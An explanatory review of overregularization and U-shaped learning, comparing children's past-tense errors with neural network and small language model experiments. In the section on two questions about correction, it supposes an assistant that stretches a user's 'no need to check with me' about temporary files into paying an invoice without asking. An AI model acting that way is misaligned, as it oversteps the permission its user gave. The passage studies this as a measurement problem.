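# Overregularization and U-shaped learning when language models learn from verbal corrections

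## How children overapply the past-tense rule, and how a model can be compared with them

Overregularization means applying a regular pattern to a word that is an exception to it. The standard example is the English past tense. Most verbs take "-ed", but about 180 are irregular, and young children sometimes add "-ed" to these too, saying "goed", "comed" or "breaked". Psychologists have written about these errors for more than a century, partly because of when they appear. A child often says "went" for months, then starts saying "goed" as well, and only later goes back to using "went" alone.

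Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also have to learn patterns together with their exceptions, and users often correct them in words. A correction might stop a model from applying a rule too widely, or the model might apply the correction itself too widely. The research on children is relevant to both possibilities, and the long debate over it has shown how easily a period of errors can go unnoticed in the data.

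### One verb in three stages

Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, followed a boy they call Brian from his second birthday until just before his fourth. The 330 hours of recordings, mostly of meals and play with his mother, captured roughly 8 to 10% of what he said in the weeks they covered, compared with 1 or 2% in earlier studies of this kind.

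Brian first said "went" at two years and three months. The recordings contain 21 correct uses before his first "goed", at two years and ten months, and by then his mother had said "went" 1,040 times on tape. He used both forms for about two months, then stopped saying "goed". His error rate fell from three out of four attempts in his worst week to one out of fifteen in the last week with an error. The counts below are split into these periods.

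| Period | Correct "went" | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first error | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| The two months with errors | 35 | 11 | 24% |
| Afterwards, to nearly age four | 136 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole record | 192 | 11 | 5.4% |

The last column is the overregularization rate, which nearly everyone in the field calculates in the same way:

rate = errors ÷ (errors + correct irregular past forms)

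The calculation excludes bare stems, such as "go" in "yesterday I go". Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) explain in *Overregularization* that marking a verb for past tense is a separate achievement from choosing the right way to mark it, and a child who says this has not yet done the first.

Brian's percentage correct on "go" starts at 100, drops to about 76 as he gets older, and then returns to 100. This pattern, in which performance on the same items starts out good, gets worse and then recovers, is called a U-shaped curve. Neural simulations have produced the same shape, for example in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026). Even at the bottom of the U, Brian was right about three times in four, and the figure for the whole record, 5.4%, does not show the drop.

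### How rare the errors are, and the blocking account

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) found a median overregularization rate of 2.5% in 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the spontaneous speech of 83 children. The utterances came from CHILDES, the main public archive of transcribed talk between children and caregivers. Errors began in the third year of life and continued at a roughly constant low rate into the school years. They affected most irregular verbs but never outnumbered the correct forms. This study did the most to change the long-standing textbook account, which described a stage in which "goed" replaces "went" altogether.

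Children vary a good deal around that median. In the 1990 version of the study, which reports rates for 25 individual children, most were near the bottom of the range and several made no errors. Adam and Sarah, two of the most heavily recorded children in the archive, had rates of 2% and 3%. Only three children exceeded 8%, and one of them, Abe, whose father had recorded him for a dissertation, reached 23%.

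Error rates vary even more between verbs. Abe said "went" correctly 113 times and got it wrong 57 times, an error rate of 34%. He got "come" wrong 74% of the time, but made only 3 errors in 280 uses of "say" and never overregularized "forget" in 67 uses. Much of this variation follows how often parents use a verb's irregular past form. The more often they use it, the less often their child overregularizes the verb.

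Marcus and colleagues explain all this with the blocking account, in which speakers have a memory for irregular forms and a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. If a speaker retrieves "sang" as the past tense of "sing", the retrieved form blocks the rule. If retrieval fails, the speaker applies the rule and says "singed". The 1990 version illustrates this with "shend", an obsolete verb meaning to shame. Most adults asked for its past tense will say "shended" because they have never heard the correct form, "shent", and so cannot retrieve it. Similarly, a three-year-old who has heard "sang" only a few times may fail to retrieve it and say "singed".

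The account explains why children make fewer errors on frequent verbs, since each hearing strengthens the memory. It also explains why the errors fade gradually. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say “breaked”?*, puts the error rate at 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first graders, 1% for fourth graders and about one in 25,000 for adults, who on this view have the same grammar as children but better memories. Finally, the account explains why the errors begin only after children learn the "-ed" rule, since before then a failed retrieval leaves only the bare stem. Before his errors began, Adam marked regular verbs for past tense in 8% of the places that required it, compared with 73% during the period when he was making the errors.

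The recovery needs no correction either. A child who keeps hearing "went" will end up retrieving it reliably, whether or not anyone objects to "goed". (Whether parents do object, and whether it helps, is a dispute of its own.)

### Why a low average can hide a long spell of errors

Marcus and his co-workers recognized that a low average error rate could hide a short period of frequent errors. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% of irregular verbs wrong for one month would average 3.3%. They therefore checked each child's rate month by month. The highest monthly rate was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and about 50% for Abe. Individual verbs also didn't seem to go through brief periods in which the child always got them wrong. Adam, for example, regularized the past tense of "feel" at two years eleven months and again at five years two months. The researchers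 concluded that the low rate was real and that the children's grammar had no defect to unlearn.

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, accepts that the average error rates were low but denies that they support blocking. He defends a competition account, in which a child who has both the rule and the irregular form accepts both "seed" and "saw" for a while. The child hears only "saw" from others, so it gradually replaces "seed". This account seems to imply many errors during the competition, but Maratsos argues that the transcripts would miss most of them.

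He points out that Adam's recordings amount to about 45 minutes a week. If a small child talks for some 40 hours a week, the tapes hold about one-fiftieth of what Adam said, and he may have used a verb 250 times if it appears five times in the transcripts. Suppose a child must hear "saw" a fixed number of times before settling on it, and that errors start at half of all uses and fall steadily to zero. Because "see" is so common, the child would reach that number within weeks. Averaged over nearly three years of recordings, the error rate would round to zero, even though the child went through a period of using both forms. He says the exact assumptions are guesses, but a wide range of guesses gives the same result.

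Pooling adds to the problem because an overall rate counts every use of every verb, so it mostly reflects the few very common verbs, which children should get right under any account. In Abe's overall rate, "say" alone counted for almost twice as much as all the verbs he was recorded using fewer than ten times combined. The most striking case in Maratsos's reanalysis, quoted by Maslen and colleagues, is Adam, whose overall rate was 3.6% but whose rate for verbs recorded one to nine times was 54%. Those verbs made up 22 of his 53 irregular verbs.

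Marcus and his co-workers had excluded rarely recorded verbs because one error in two uses is little evidence of how often a child gets a verb wrong. That is fair for any single verb, but Maratsos replied, also fairly, that an average over a group of verbs is much more reliable than the rate for any one of them. A more serious worry is that the children might have made all these errors before learning the irregular forms, when errors are expected under blocking. Maratsos therefore counted only uses after the first recorded correct use of each verb, and the error rates for rarely recorded verbs remained high in all three children he studied.

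Abe's record is the strongest evidence against the view that remembering the correct form quickly ends the errors. Of the fifteen verbs for which his record is richest, eight had error rates that fell to zero only slowly, after months in which he used both forms. Three showed no clear decline by the end, and three were hardly ever wrong. Only "fall" followed the pattern that blocking predicts, with a run of errors that nearly ended soon after his first correct "fell". Abe had a large vocabulary, spoke fluently and supplied past-tense endings more reliably than Adam or Sarah, so a poor memory for words seems an unlikely explanation. He stood out because he mastered the regular past tense early relative to the irregular one, so the rule competed strongly with the irregular forms from the start.

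Maratsos was extrapolating from thin samples. Brian's recordings, four or more times as dense, came closer to a direct test. His overall rate was 7.8%, high for a child but within the range that Marcus and his co-workers had reported. Week by week it looked quite different. Scattered errors appeared from two years and five months, they became continuous at two years and ten months, and they peaked at 43.5% a month later. Sorting his verbs by how often they were recorded gives this:

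| Uses on the recordings | Number of verbs | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 29 | 23.1% |
| 10–49 | 16 | 13.75% |
| 50–99 | 3 | 14.27% |
| 100 or more | 4 | 1.85% |

The peak of 43.5% deserves some caution because it is the highest of fifty samples, picked out after the fact, and some weekly samples were small. The middle rows of the table are more reliable. Brian probably said the verbs that he used ten to 49 times on tape hundreds of times in life and heard them well over a thousand times, and he still got them wrong about one time in seven. He regularized "come" on and off for almost a year, although he had said "came" correctly 18 times in the recordings before the first error. "Go" was the only verb that showed a substantial run of errors and then a clean recovery. He kept making errors on six others more or less until the recordings ended.

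Maslen and colleagues regard this as a substantial failure of the blocking account. They also point to "droved", which made up ten of Brian's eleven errors on "drive". To say "droved", a child must have retrieved "drove", and retrieval is supposed to block the rule. An explanation already given in the 1990 paper weakens this second argument: a child may retrieve "drove" without the information that it is already past, and then inflect it like any other stem. The length of the error periods is harder to explain. One could assume that practising retrieval takes hundreds of attempts, but then, as Maratsos observes, blocking and competition no longer make different predictions. The data also come from only one child. The dispute over mechanism therefore remains open, though the idea that children stop making errors on a form soon after learning it looks hard to maintain.

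Whichever side is right, a flat average is poor evidence that no dip occurred, in children or in machines. If accuracy on each verb dips briefly and at a different time, the average over verbs will show a low, roughly constant error rate, and a few very common verbs can flatten even that. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) describes a related finding from research on children, who switch back and forth between right and wrong forms of many irregular verbs without showing a single large U across all of them. The remedy is to track individual verbs, test them often, and report rare and common ones separately.

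Small samples can also mislead in the opposite direction, because chance alone can produce a dip, just as a fair coin will sooner or later give heads, tails, heads. Marcus and colleagues criticized an early neural-network study for this, since it counted any verb produced once correctly and then once incorrectly as U-shaped.

### What a language model is, and what it finds probable

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number for how likely it is to come next. After "Yesterday she", the token "went" might receive a fairly high number and "goed" a tiny one. Multiplying these numbers along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

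P(sentence) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

A model "finds a sentence probable" when this product is comparatively large. The product doesn't measure whether the sentence is grammatical. A long sentence has a lower probability than a short one because its product includes more fractions, and a correct sentence about an obscure mineral may well have a lower probability than an ungrammatical one about the weather.

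Researchers therefore test grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the point at issue: "Yesterday she went home" and "Yesterday she goed home". The two sentences have the same subject matter and length, so any difference in the probabilities a model gives them mostly reflects the form of the verb. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) gave this practice a theoretical basis and checked it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The difference in probability within a pair tracked the difference in human judgments, but probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences were unrelated.

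A minimal pair tests which form a model finds more probable, while a transcript records how often a child says each form. If a model gives "went" nine times the probability of "goed", it passes the minimal pair every time. Yet in text sampled from the model, about one in ten of these past tenses will be "goed", a higher rate than most of the children in CHILDES showed. Scored by minimal pairs, Adam would have been faultless on most of his common verbs throughout the years when he was making errors. A closer counterpart to the child's error rate is the probability of "goed" divided by the combined probability of "goed" and "went". Changes in that ratio can reveal a dip that pass-or-fail scores would miss.

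Parents almost never say "goed", so a child who says it must have constructed it. The same inference fails for a model trained on the internet. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) searched the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for regularized forms of 92 irregular English verbs and found them for all 92, including "beginned" and "thinked". If GPT-2 writes "thinked", it may be applying a rule or repeating something from a web page. This is one reason to use small models trained only on speech addressed to children, although even that speech contains some regularized forms. Brian's mother regularized the plural of "leaf" so often that Maslen and colleagues had to drop the word from their count.

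A model's behaviour can change in three ways, and a correction can enter through either of the last two or, less directly, through the first. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns "went" at this stage, along with most of what it knows. The second is later training, which adjusts the same weights using far fewer examples, selected by developers, or scores for the model's own answers. These changes also last, and they can affect the model's behaviour in situations that none of the examples contained.

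The third way is to correct the model in conversation, which leaves its weights unchanged. The model computes each next token from the text of the current conversation, so a user who types "the past tense of 'go' is 'went'" changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The effect ends with the conversation unless some software saves the correction and inserts it into a later one. By contrast, whatever a child retains from a parent's correction goes into the same memory as everything else.

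### Two questions about correction

A verbal correction is feedback in words about what a learner said or did. It may name the error, give the right form or state a rule.

One question is whether correction fixes an overapplied rule. The model already produces a form like "goed", and a user or trainer points out the error. The correction succeeds if the model switches to "went" and still forms regular verbs like "walked" correctly.

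The other question is whether a model overapplies the correction itself. Suppose an assistant that can act on a computer asks permission before deleting some temporary files, and its user replies, "no need to check with me". A week later, the assistant pays an invoice without asking. The payment was outside the remark's scope, meaning the situations the user meant it to cover. Applying a correction outside its scope is called overreach.

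In both errors, a general pattern is applied to a case that should have been exempt, but the correction plays a different role in each. "Goed" appears before any correction, and the correction is meant to remove it. In overreach, the correction causes the error, because before the remark about the files, the assistant would have asked about the invoice. Evidence about one error therefore does not automatically apply to the other. A form of feedback could be excellent at removing errors because it changes behaviour strongly, and spread too far for the same reason.

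The two cases also differ in how clearly the right answer is defined. The past tense of "go" is "went", and a child will hear it thousands of times without any effort by the parents. The scope of a correction like "no need to check with me" depends on what the user meant, which the words only partly specify, and the model doesn't get thousands of further examples to narrow it down. A study of overreach therefore has to decide in advance which new situations a correction covers, and some of those decisions will be debatable.

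### Three measurements for a U

A U-shaped curve falls and then recovers, so a study must measure the same items at least three times to show one. *Statistical points and pitfalls*, a guide to analysing growth, notes that two time points show how much something changed but not the shape of the change.

Brian's use of "went" shows how a study that tests a child only twice can get accurate results and still miss the U. He would have been perfect at both two years nine months and three years one month, so a study that tested him at those ages would have reported no change. Tests at two years nine months and two years eleven months would have shown him losing a word he knew, while tests at two years eleven months and three years one month would have shown only improvement.

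Detecting a U-shaped curve takes at least three measurements, made at the right times. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* warns that long gaps between tests can miss a curve entirely. Pauls, Macha and Petermann (2013), in *U-Shaped Development*, add that the apparent course of development can depend on whether researchers test children yearly, monthly or daily, so some published U-shaped curves may result from the testing schedule. They also give an example of stopping too early. A child in therapy who replaces an old habit with a better one may do worse for a while, and a therapist who expects steady improvement may then abandon a treatment that was working.

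The first arm of the U has to be tested separately, because a run of early successes may be luck. Marcus and colleagues compare this to drawing cards from a full deck, with replacement, until a black king appears. The first one may take a while even though the deck never changes. If a child's true error rate is p throughout, the chance of getting the first n irregular verbs all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adam produced 424 correct forms before his first error, and his overall error rate was 1.8%. If his true rate had never changed, the chance of such a run would be less than one in a thousand. The result for Sarah, who produced 253, was much the same. Eve produced only eight correct forms before her first error, and the chance of that was 54%, so we can't tell from her record whether she got worse at all. It also matters that the children made errors on verbs they had earlier got right, as Adam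 did with 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularized.

With a model, most of these difficulties are practical. Developers can save copies of it at many points in training and test each copy on the same thousand sentences, which nobody can do with a two-year-old. Many experiments on correction nevertheless measure a model only twice, before and after the correction.

Two measurements can be enough to detect overreach. *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study*, a methods paper on a long-running study of children, notes that two rounds of data can work well when something happens to the subjects in between, and a correction is such an event. Suppose an assistant asks before paying invoices, then hears the remark about temporary files, and afterwards pays without asking. If an identical copy that never received the remark still asks, the remark caused the overreach. The experiment can't show whether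 the assistant would have started asking again after another week of use or another round of training, so a third measurement is needed to distinguish a dip from a lasting change.

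## Why neural networks lose and regain exceptions

The first neural network famous for a U-shaped learning curve on the English past tense dates from 1986. It started a long argument about whether the dip in accuracy came from the network or from how its designers arranged the training.

### The 1986 network and the objection to its dip

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described a network that turned verb stems into past tenses, both regular and irregular, without containing any explicit rule. It could only accept inputs of a fixed size, so they represented each word by the overlapping groups of three sounds in it. "Cat" has three such groups: the start of the word plus "ca", then "cat", then "at" plus the end of the word. They broke the groups down further into phonetic features, such as whether a sound is voiced, so that every word became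 a long list of features, each present (+1) or absent (−1). The network then worked out each feature of the past tense separately:

the feature is present if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features of the stem, and the network learns the constant b and the weights w. Whenever the network predicted a feature wrongly, training moved that feature's weights a little towards the right answer. Rumelhart and McClelland turned the predicted features back into a word by picking a few candidates by hand, such as "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked", and choosing the one that fitted the features best.

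Accuracy on irregular verbs can dip because all verbs share the same weights. A change that helps the network add "-ed" to "walk" also alters its output for other verbs with some of the same sounds. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network with several passes over irregular verbs, then flooded it with regular ones. While the list was short, the network could fit each verb more or less separately. Once the regular verbs were added, most of the adjustments favoured "-ed", and the network began to regularize irregular verbs it had been getting right. It got them right again only with further training on the full list.

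In a 1988 rebuttal, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the dip came from the sudden change in the training vocabulary. Rumelhart and McClelland had justified the change by arguing that a young child's first verbs are disproportionately irregular. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant while they learn, and that the verbs young children understand or use show no early skew towards irregulars. If that is right, a sudden increase in regular verbs does not explain why a child starts saying "goed".

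They also estimated that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. It produced "ated" for "eat", which children say only if they mistake "ate" for a stem, and "pang" for "ping", a kind of error that children rarely make. Some of the trouble came from representing words as groups of three sounds. "Slit" and "silt" share no group, so the network treated them as unrelated.

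Many linguists thought the rebuttal applied to neural networks in general. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won, although the network's core ideas had by then spread through much of the study of language. The critics' objections about development also persisted after the original model. Payne and Kodner recount these objections in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*. Critics held that even networks that eventually became accurate failed to reproduce children's temporary regressions, and that networks didn't share children's tendency to regularize irregular verbs rather than make regular verbs irregular.

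### A dip when the training data stay the same

A network can lose an exception without any change in its training data. Matthia Sabatelli's *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* demonstrates this using numbers in place of verbs. The network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and must output the height of a curve at that point. Over most of the range, the curve is a sine wave, sin(2πx), which represents the "-ed" rule. Between 0.55 and 0.70, the curve is 0.8 higher than the sine wave, and this stretch represents the irregular verbs. At x = 0.625, the sine wave is at −0.71 but the correct answer is 0.09, so a network that answers −0.71 has made the equivalent of saying "goed".

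Sabatelli trained a small network, with two layers of 128 units, on 256 points, about 15% of which were exceptions. The network went through these points 1,200 times, with regular points and exceptions mixed throughout. Sabatelli ran the experiment 20 times, each with a different random seed and therefore different starting conditions.

In this set-up the rule's answer and the correct answer are known at every point, so a single number can describe where the network stands between them. Sabatelli calls it the exception offset:

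Δ = average of (network's output − sine wave) for x between 0.58 and 0.67

An offset of 0 means the network applies the rule to the exception, and an offset of 0.8 means it gets the exception right. The average leaves out the edges of the shifted stretch, where the correct answer jumps from one curve to the other.

During training the offset fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then climbed towards 0.8. The error on regular points went on shrinking while the exceptions got worse, so the network was not simply becoming worse at everything. Sabatelli measures the size of the drop by the overregularization depth:

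D = Δ at the peak − Δ at the trough that follows

In this case D is 0.65 − 0.43 = 0.22.

The depth depends strongly on how common the exceptions are. When they made up 2.5% of the training points, or about six points out of 256, D was about 0.5. It shrank steadily as their share rose and was almost zero at 40%. A likely reason lies in what training tries to reduce, which is the average error over all points:

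total error = (1 − p) × error on regular points + p × error on exceptions

When exceptions make up 2.5% of the data, an improvement on the regular points lowers the total error 39 times as much as an equal improvement on the exceptions. At 40%, it lowers the error only 1.5 times as much. When exceptions are rare, the network can therefore reduce its total error by fitting the sine wave closely on both sides of the shifted stretch, even if this also pulls down its predictions for the exceptions. Once the regular points fit well, most of the remaining error comes from the exceptions, so further training mainly corrects those. Sabatelli also connects the result to networks' known tendency to learn broad, slowly varying shapes before fine detail.

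Some arithmetic on the curves suggests that part of the early success on exceptions may be an accident of where the shifted stretch lies. The correct answers average about 0.10 between 0.58 and 0.67, and 0.12 over the whole range. A network that had learned only the overall average, and answered 0.12 everywhere, would have an offset of about 0.82 and would appear to have mastered the exceptions. A child's early "went" can't arise this way, since no averaging over other verbs would produce it.

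The same accident may explain why one of the curves produced no dip. Sabatelli repeated the experiment with three other regular curves, keeping the shifted stretch and the 0.8 offset. Two gave a dip, including one in which the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. The third, 4(x − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4πx), gave a depth of only 0.005. On that curve the correct answers for the exceptions average about 1.28, far above the overall average of 0.12. The network's output has to rise the whole way to reach them, so the network has no early success to lose. Sabatelli leaves open which properties of a problem lead to a dip. Moving the shifted stretch along the curve would be an easy way to test whether this is one of them.

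A regression on a sine wave is weak evidence about language. Its exceptions are neighbours that all break the rule in the same way, so they resemble "sing", "ring" and "drink" more than "go". It also has no counterpart to word frequency. Irregular verbs are a small minority of English verbs but include most of the verbs people use most often, so it isn't clear what share of exceptions in the experiment would match a child's experience. The experiment does show that a network can lose and regain exceptions without a change in the training data, which removes one reason to think that this happens only when an experimenter arranges it.

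### Networks that learn from lists of verbs

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the original verb task with a much better network, an encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the stem one sound at a time, and the decoder produces the past tense the same way. The network can therefore represent "slit" and "silt" as different orderings of the same sounds, and it can handle words of any length.

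The network trained on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. Each training verb appeared once in every pass, and the list never changed. After 100 passes, the network got nearly all of its training verbs right, including 97.6% of the irregular ones, and about 99% of unfamiliar regular verbs. It regularized most irregular verbs that it hadn't seen in training, giving "throwed" for "throw", as an adult who didn't know the word might. It never produced anything like "ated". Pinker and Prince's complaints about accuracy don't apply to this network.

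The network showed no overall U. Single verbs, however, switched back and forth before they settled. This is what happened to "fly":

| Pass through the list | Past tense of "fly" |
|---|---|
| 6 | flied |
| 31 | flew |
| 40 | flied |
| 42 | flay |
| 47 | flied |
| 56 | flew |
| 62 | flied |
| 70 onwards | flew |

Between passes 31 and 70 the network gained "flew", lost it and regained it twice. Each loss and recovery is a small U-shaped curve for a single verb. This probably happens because the network adjusts its weights for some 3,000 other verbs between encounters with "fly". Nearly all of these verbs are regular, and some, such as "try", rhyme with "fly". Until the preference for "flew" is strong enough, those adjustments can change the answer back to "flied". Unlike a child, who typically starts with the correct form, the network started with an error. Kirov and Cotterell don't claim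 that their network accurately models how children learn.

All these results came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested how much the results depended on that one network by training 20 copies with different random seeds, ten on each of two versions of the verb list. All the copies became nearly perfect on the verbs they were trained on, but they differed on invented verbs such as "scride", for which an earlier experiment had recorded how many adults said "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid".

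Corkery and colleagues correlated each network's probabilities with the adults' choices. Depending on the seed, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were at the high end of these ranges, so their network was probably not typical.

Perhaps each network should count as one person rather than as a model of the average person. To test this, Corkery and colleagues pooled 50 networks and compared them with the group of adults. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular forms. An older program that uses explicit rules fitted the adults better on six of eight measures. The pooled networks also favored irregular forms too often, doing so for four of the invented verbs, while the adults did so only for "chind", which they left unchanged.

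These experiments concern adults' intuitions about new words and don't test for dips in accuracy during learning. They still matter here because networks can give the same answers for nearly every real verb but differ widely on other words, so a dip in one network's accuracy during training may not appear in another's. A claim about U-shaped curves therefore needs results from several random seeds, with a separate curve for each verb and seed.

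Corkery and colleagues also found that their networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right after ten passes through the training data. The networks learned regular verbs very quickly and irregular ones slowly, so they showed almost none of the early success with irregular verbs that begins a U-shaped curve. Yet this was also when they matched adults best on invented verbs, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. More training taught them the real exceptions but made their responses to invented verbs less like people's.

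The first stage may be missing partly because both studies counted every verb equally, regardless of how often it occurs. They did so because there is evidence that people generalize from the number of different verbs that follow a pattern and largely ignore how often each verb occurs. Equal counting may be right for learning the rule, but it removes the frequent exposure that helps children learn very common exceptions like "went" early.

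### Networks that learn from speech to children

Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, trained language models on running text because children don't learn from lists of stems and past tenses. They tested the models with minimal pairs. Their main training text was about five million words of American speech to children from CHILDES, with Wikipedia text for comparison. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put a child's exposure at no more than ten million words a year, so five million words is at least half a year's worth.

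Two of the models, versions of nanoGPT with 30 million and 11 million weights, predict text from left to right. The third, BabyBERTa, has 8.5 million weights and fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Haga and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds, in most cases on text split into single characters. They then built 1,000 test sets, each with three versions of a sentence, such as "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article". At each point in training they tested only verbs whose stem and past tense had both already appeared, because they wanted to know whether a model loses forms it has had a chance to learn.

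Averaged over all verbs, most of the curves for the character-level nanoGPT models dipped in the first 4,000 training steps, but they differed from a child's curve at both ends. In all but one case the models started at about 50% (the score expected from guessing) or below, and they finished close to 50%, so they never reached the third stage, in which a child gets nearly everything right. BabyBERTa preferred the overregularized form more than 80% of the time for most of its training. A tokenizer that split off the past-tense ending raised the final score only to about 60%.

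Haga and colleagues then sorted the verbs into eight classes by how they form the past tense. One class came closer to the pattern in children. It contains "bring", "have", "buy", "make", "catch" and "teach", which change their vowel or lose a consonant and end in "t" or "d". For about the first 1,000 steps, the model preferred the overregularized forms of these verbs. It then preferred the correct forms until about step 2,000, went back to the overregularized ones until about step 4,000, and then gradually moved towards the correct forms. The dip was clearest for "have" and "make".

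This is the best evidence in the study for a child-like dip, but it is limited. Children show nothing like the model's initial period of errors. The model's preferences were still oscillating at the end of training, and Haga and colleagues warn that small models trained on little data are unstable anyway. The class was also one of eight and was singled out after the results were in. With eight noisy curves, one may dip at the right time by chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger because all five seeds were plotted separately and because a few verbs in other classes, such as "lose", "break" and "come", had similar curves. Most of these verbs have a past tense spelled much like the stem, which suggests that the model was responding to spelling. A verb's frequency in the training text explained little.

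The model ended up preferring the wrong forms in five of the eight verb classes. For "build", "bend" and "spend", the preference reached 90%. Haga and colleagues offer two explanations. Many test sentences contain no word like "yesterday", so the model may not have detected that the verb should be in the past tense. It may then have preferred "writed" because it resembles the common word "write". The training text may also have been too small.

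The tests themselves may also bias the results. Kodner, Payne and Heinz warn that neural models readily exploit accidental statistical cues in sets of sentence pairs. Length could be one here, since "shutted" is three characters longer than "shut" and a character-level model will tend to give it a lower probability for that reason alone. The models' preference for "shut", "hurt" and "upset" matches what children do, but it may partly reflect this difference in length. Length can't explain why the models preferred "builded" to "built", since "builded" is longer.

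The models' errors also didn't change the way children's do. Children at first mostly add "-ed" to the stem, as in "eated". Later, when errors are rare, they more often add it to the past tense, as in "ated". The nanoGPT models made the first type of error more often throughout training, even for the verb class with the child-like dip. BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia switched from one type to the other but showed no U-shaped curve.

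Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* (2025) that much of the confusion about whether such networks resemble children comes from inconsistent training and testing. Their earlier experiments, in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models* (2023), tried to copy the growth of a child's vocabulary. They trained three neural systems on lists of 100 to 1,000 English verbs, in steps of 100, drawn from speech in CHILDES, with common verbs more likely to come early. They then tested the systems on the past tenses of verbs that weren't on the lists.

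The English results showed no U-shaped curve. The best system's errors jumped at 300 verbs, but the increase came from treating regular verbs as irregular, the same kind of error as "twet" for "tweet". Children regularize irregular verbs far more often than they make this error, so the old complaint about "pang" is still partly justified. The results for Arabic plurals were no closer to how children learn. Children learning Palestinian Arabic first distinguish the masculine and feminine plural endings, then overuse the feminine one and finally recover, while the best network improved steadily. The results for German plurals were more encouraging. The endings emerged in roughly the order seen in children, and the network overused "-s" for a time.

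The English result is hard to read as evidence against a U-shaped curve, because the systems were tested only on verbs outside their training lists, and a network can't lose a form it never had. These tests show which kinds of errors the networks make on new words, but the design of Haga and colleagues is better suited to testing whether networks lose and regain known ones. The breakdown of errors also comes from only one of five random seeds, and Kodner and colleagues found that scores could vary by as much as six percentage points between seeds.

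Kodner and colleagues also object that research on children has never reported the back-and-forth pattern that Kirov and Cotterell observed. This seems too strong, because Brian and Abe both used right and wrong forms of the same verbs side by side for months. Still, using both forms in the same week differs from settling on one and then on the other. Kirov and Cotterell's record gives only the network's top answer at each pass, so it can't distinguish the two patterns. The probabilities of "flew" and "flied" at each pass could show which one occurred.

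All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The larger nanoGPT model has 30 million weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Haga and colleagues suspect that the third stage may need more weights or more training text to appear, but none of these experiments tests that. The experiments also don't show whether a large model prefers "goed" for a time early in its pretraining. Finding out would require copies of the model saved at short intervals from the very start of training, because the model would probably learn a common word like "went" then.

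### Whether a learner could avoid the dip

Sabatelli's third curve shows a network learning an exception with little or no dip. Carlucci and Case, in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning* (2013), review theorems about whether there are things that no learner could learn without a dip. They use a model of learning that E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967.

In Gold's model, a language is a set of sentences, and a grammar is a computer program that generates exactly those sentences. The learner receives the sentences one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. It never receives an incorrect sentence or a correction. After each sentence it guesses a grammar, and it succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It doesn't have to know that it has reached that point. Learning a single language is trivial in this model, because a learner could ignore the sentences and guess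 the right grammar every time. The theorems concern classes of languages, where one learner must succeed on every language in the class.

A learner is U-shaped on a class if, for some language in it and some order of the sentences, it guesses a correct grammar, later guesses an incorrect one and then returns to a correct one. The grammar that it returns to can be a different program, provided that it generates the same language. U-shapes are necessary if a ban on them would put some otherwise learnable class out of reach. Whether they are depends on what counts as success and on what the learner can remember:

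| What the learner must do, and with what memory | Are U-shapes ever necessary? |
|---|---|
| Settle on one correct grammar, with access to all past sentences | No |
| End up using at most b correct grammars, for a fixed b of 2 or more, with access to all past sentences | Yes |
| Guess only correct grammars from some point on, however many, with access to all past sentences | Yes |
| Settle on one correct grammar, using only its last guess and the current sentence | No |
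| Settle on one correct grammar, using only the current sentence and a memory with three possible states | Yes |
| Settle on one correct grammar, using only the current sentence and a fixed number of questions about whether certain items have appeared before | Yes |

The result in the second row has a short proof. Suppose that learner A never makes a U-shape and ends up alternating among at most b correct grammars. Let learner B copy A whenever A guesses a grammar for the first time, and otherwise repeat its own last guess. Once A has guessed a correct grammar, all its later guesses are correct too, because recovering from a wrong one would complete a U-shape. A can introduce only finitely many new grammars after that point, so B eventually settles on a single correct grammar. A learner that may not make U-shapes can therefore learn nothing more with several final grammars than with one.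 Other theorems show that some classes of languages can't be learned without the extra grammars, so any learner that uses several final grammars to learn those classes must make a U-shape.

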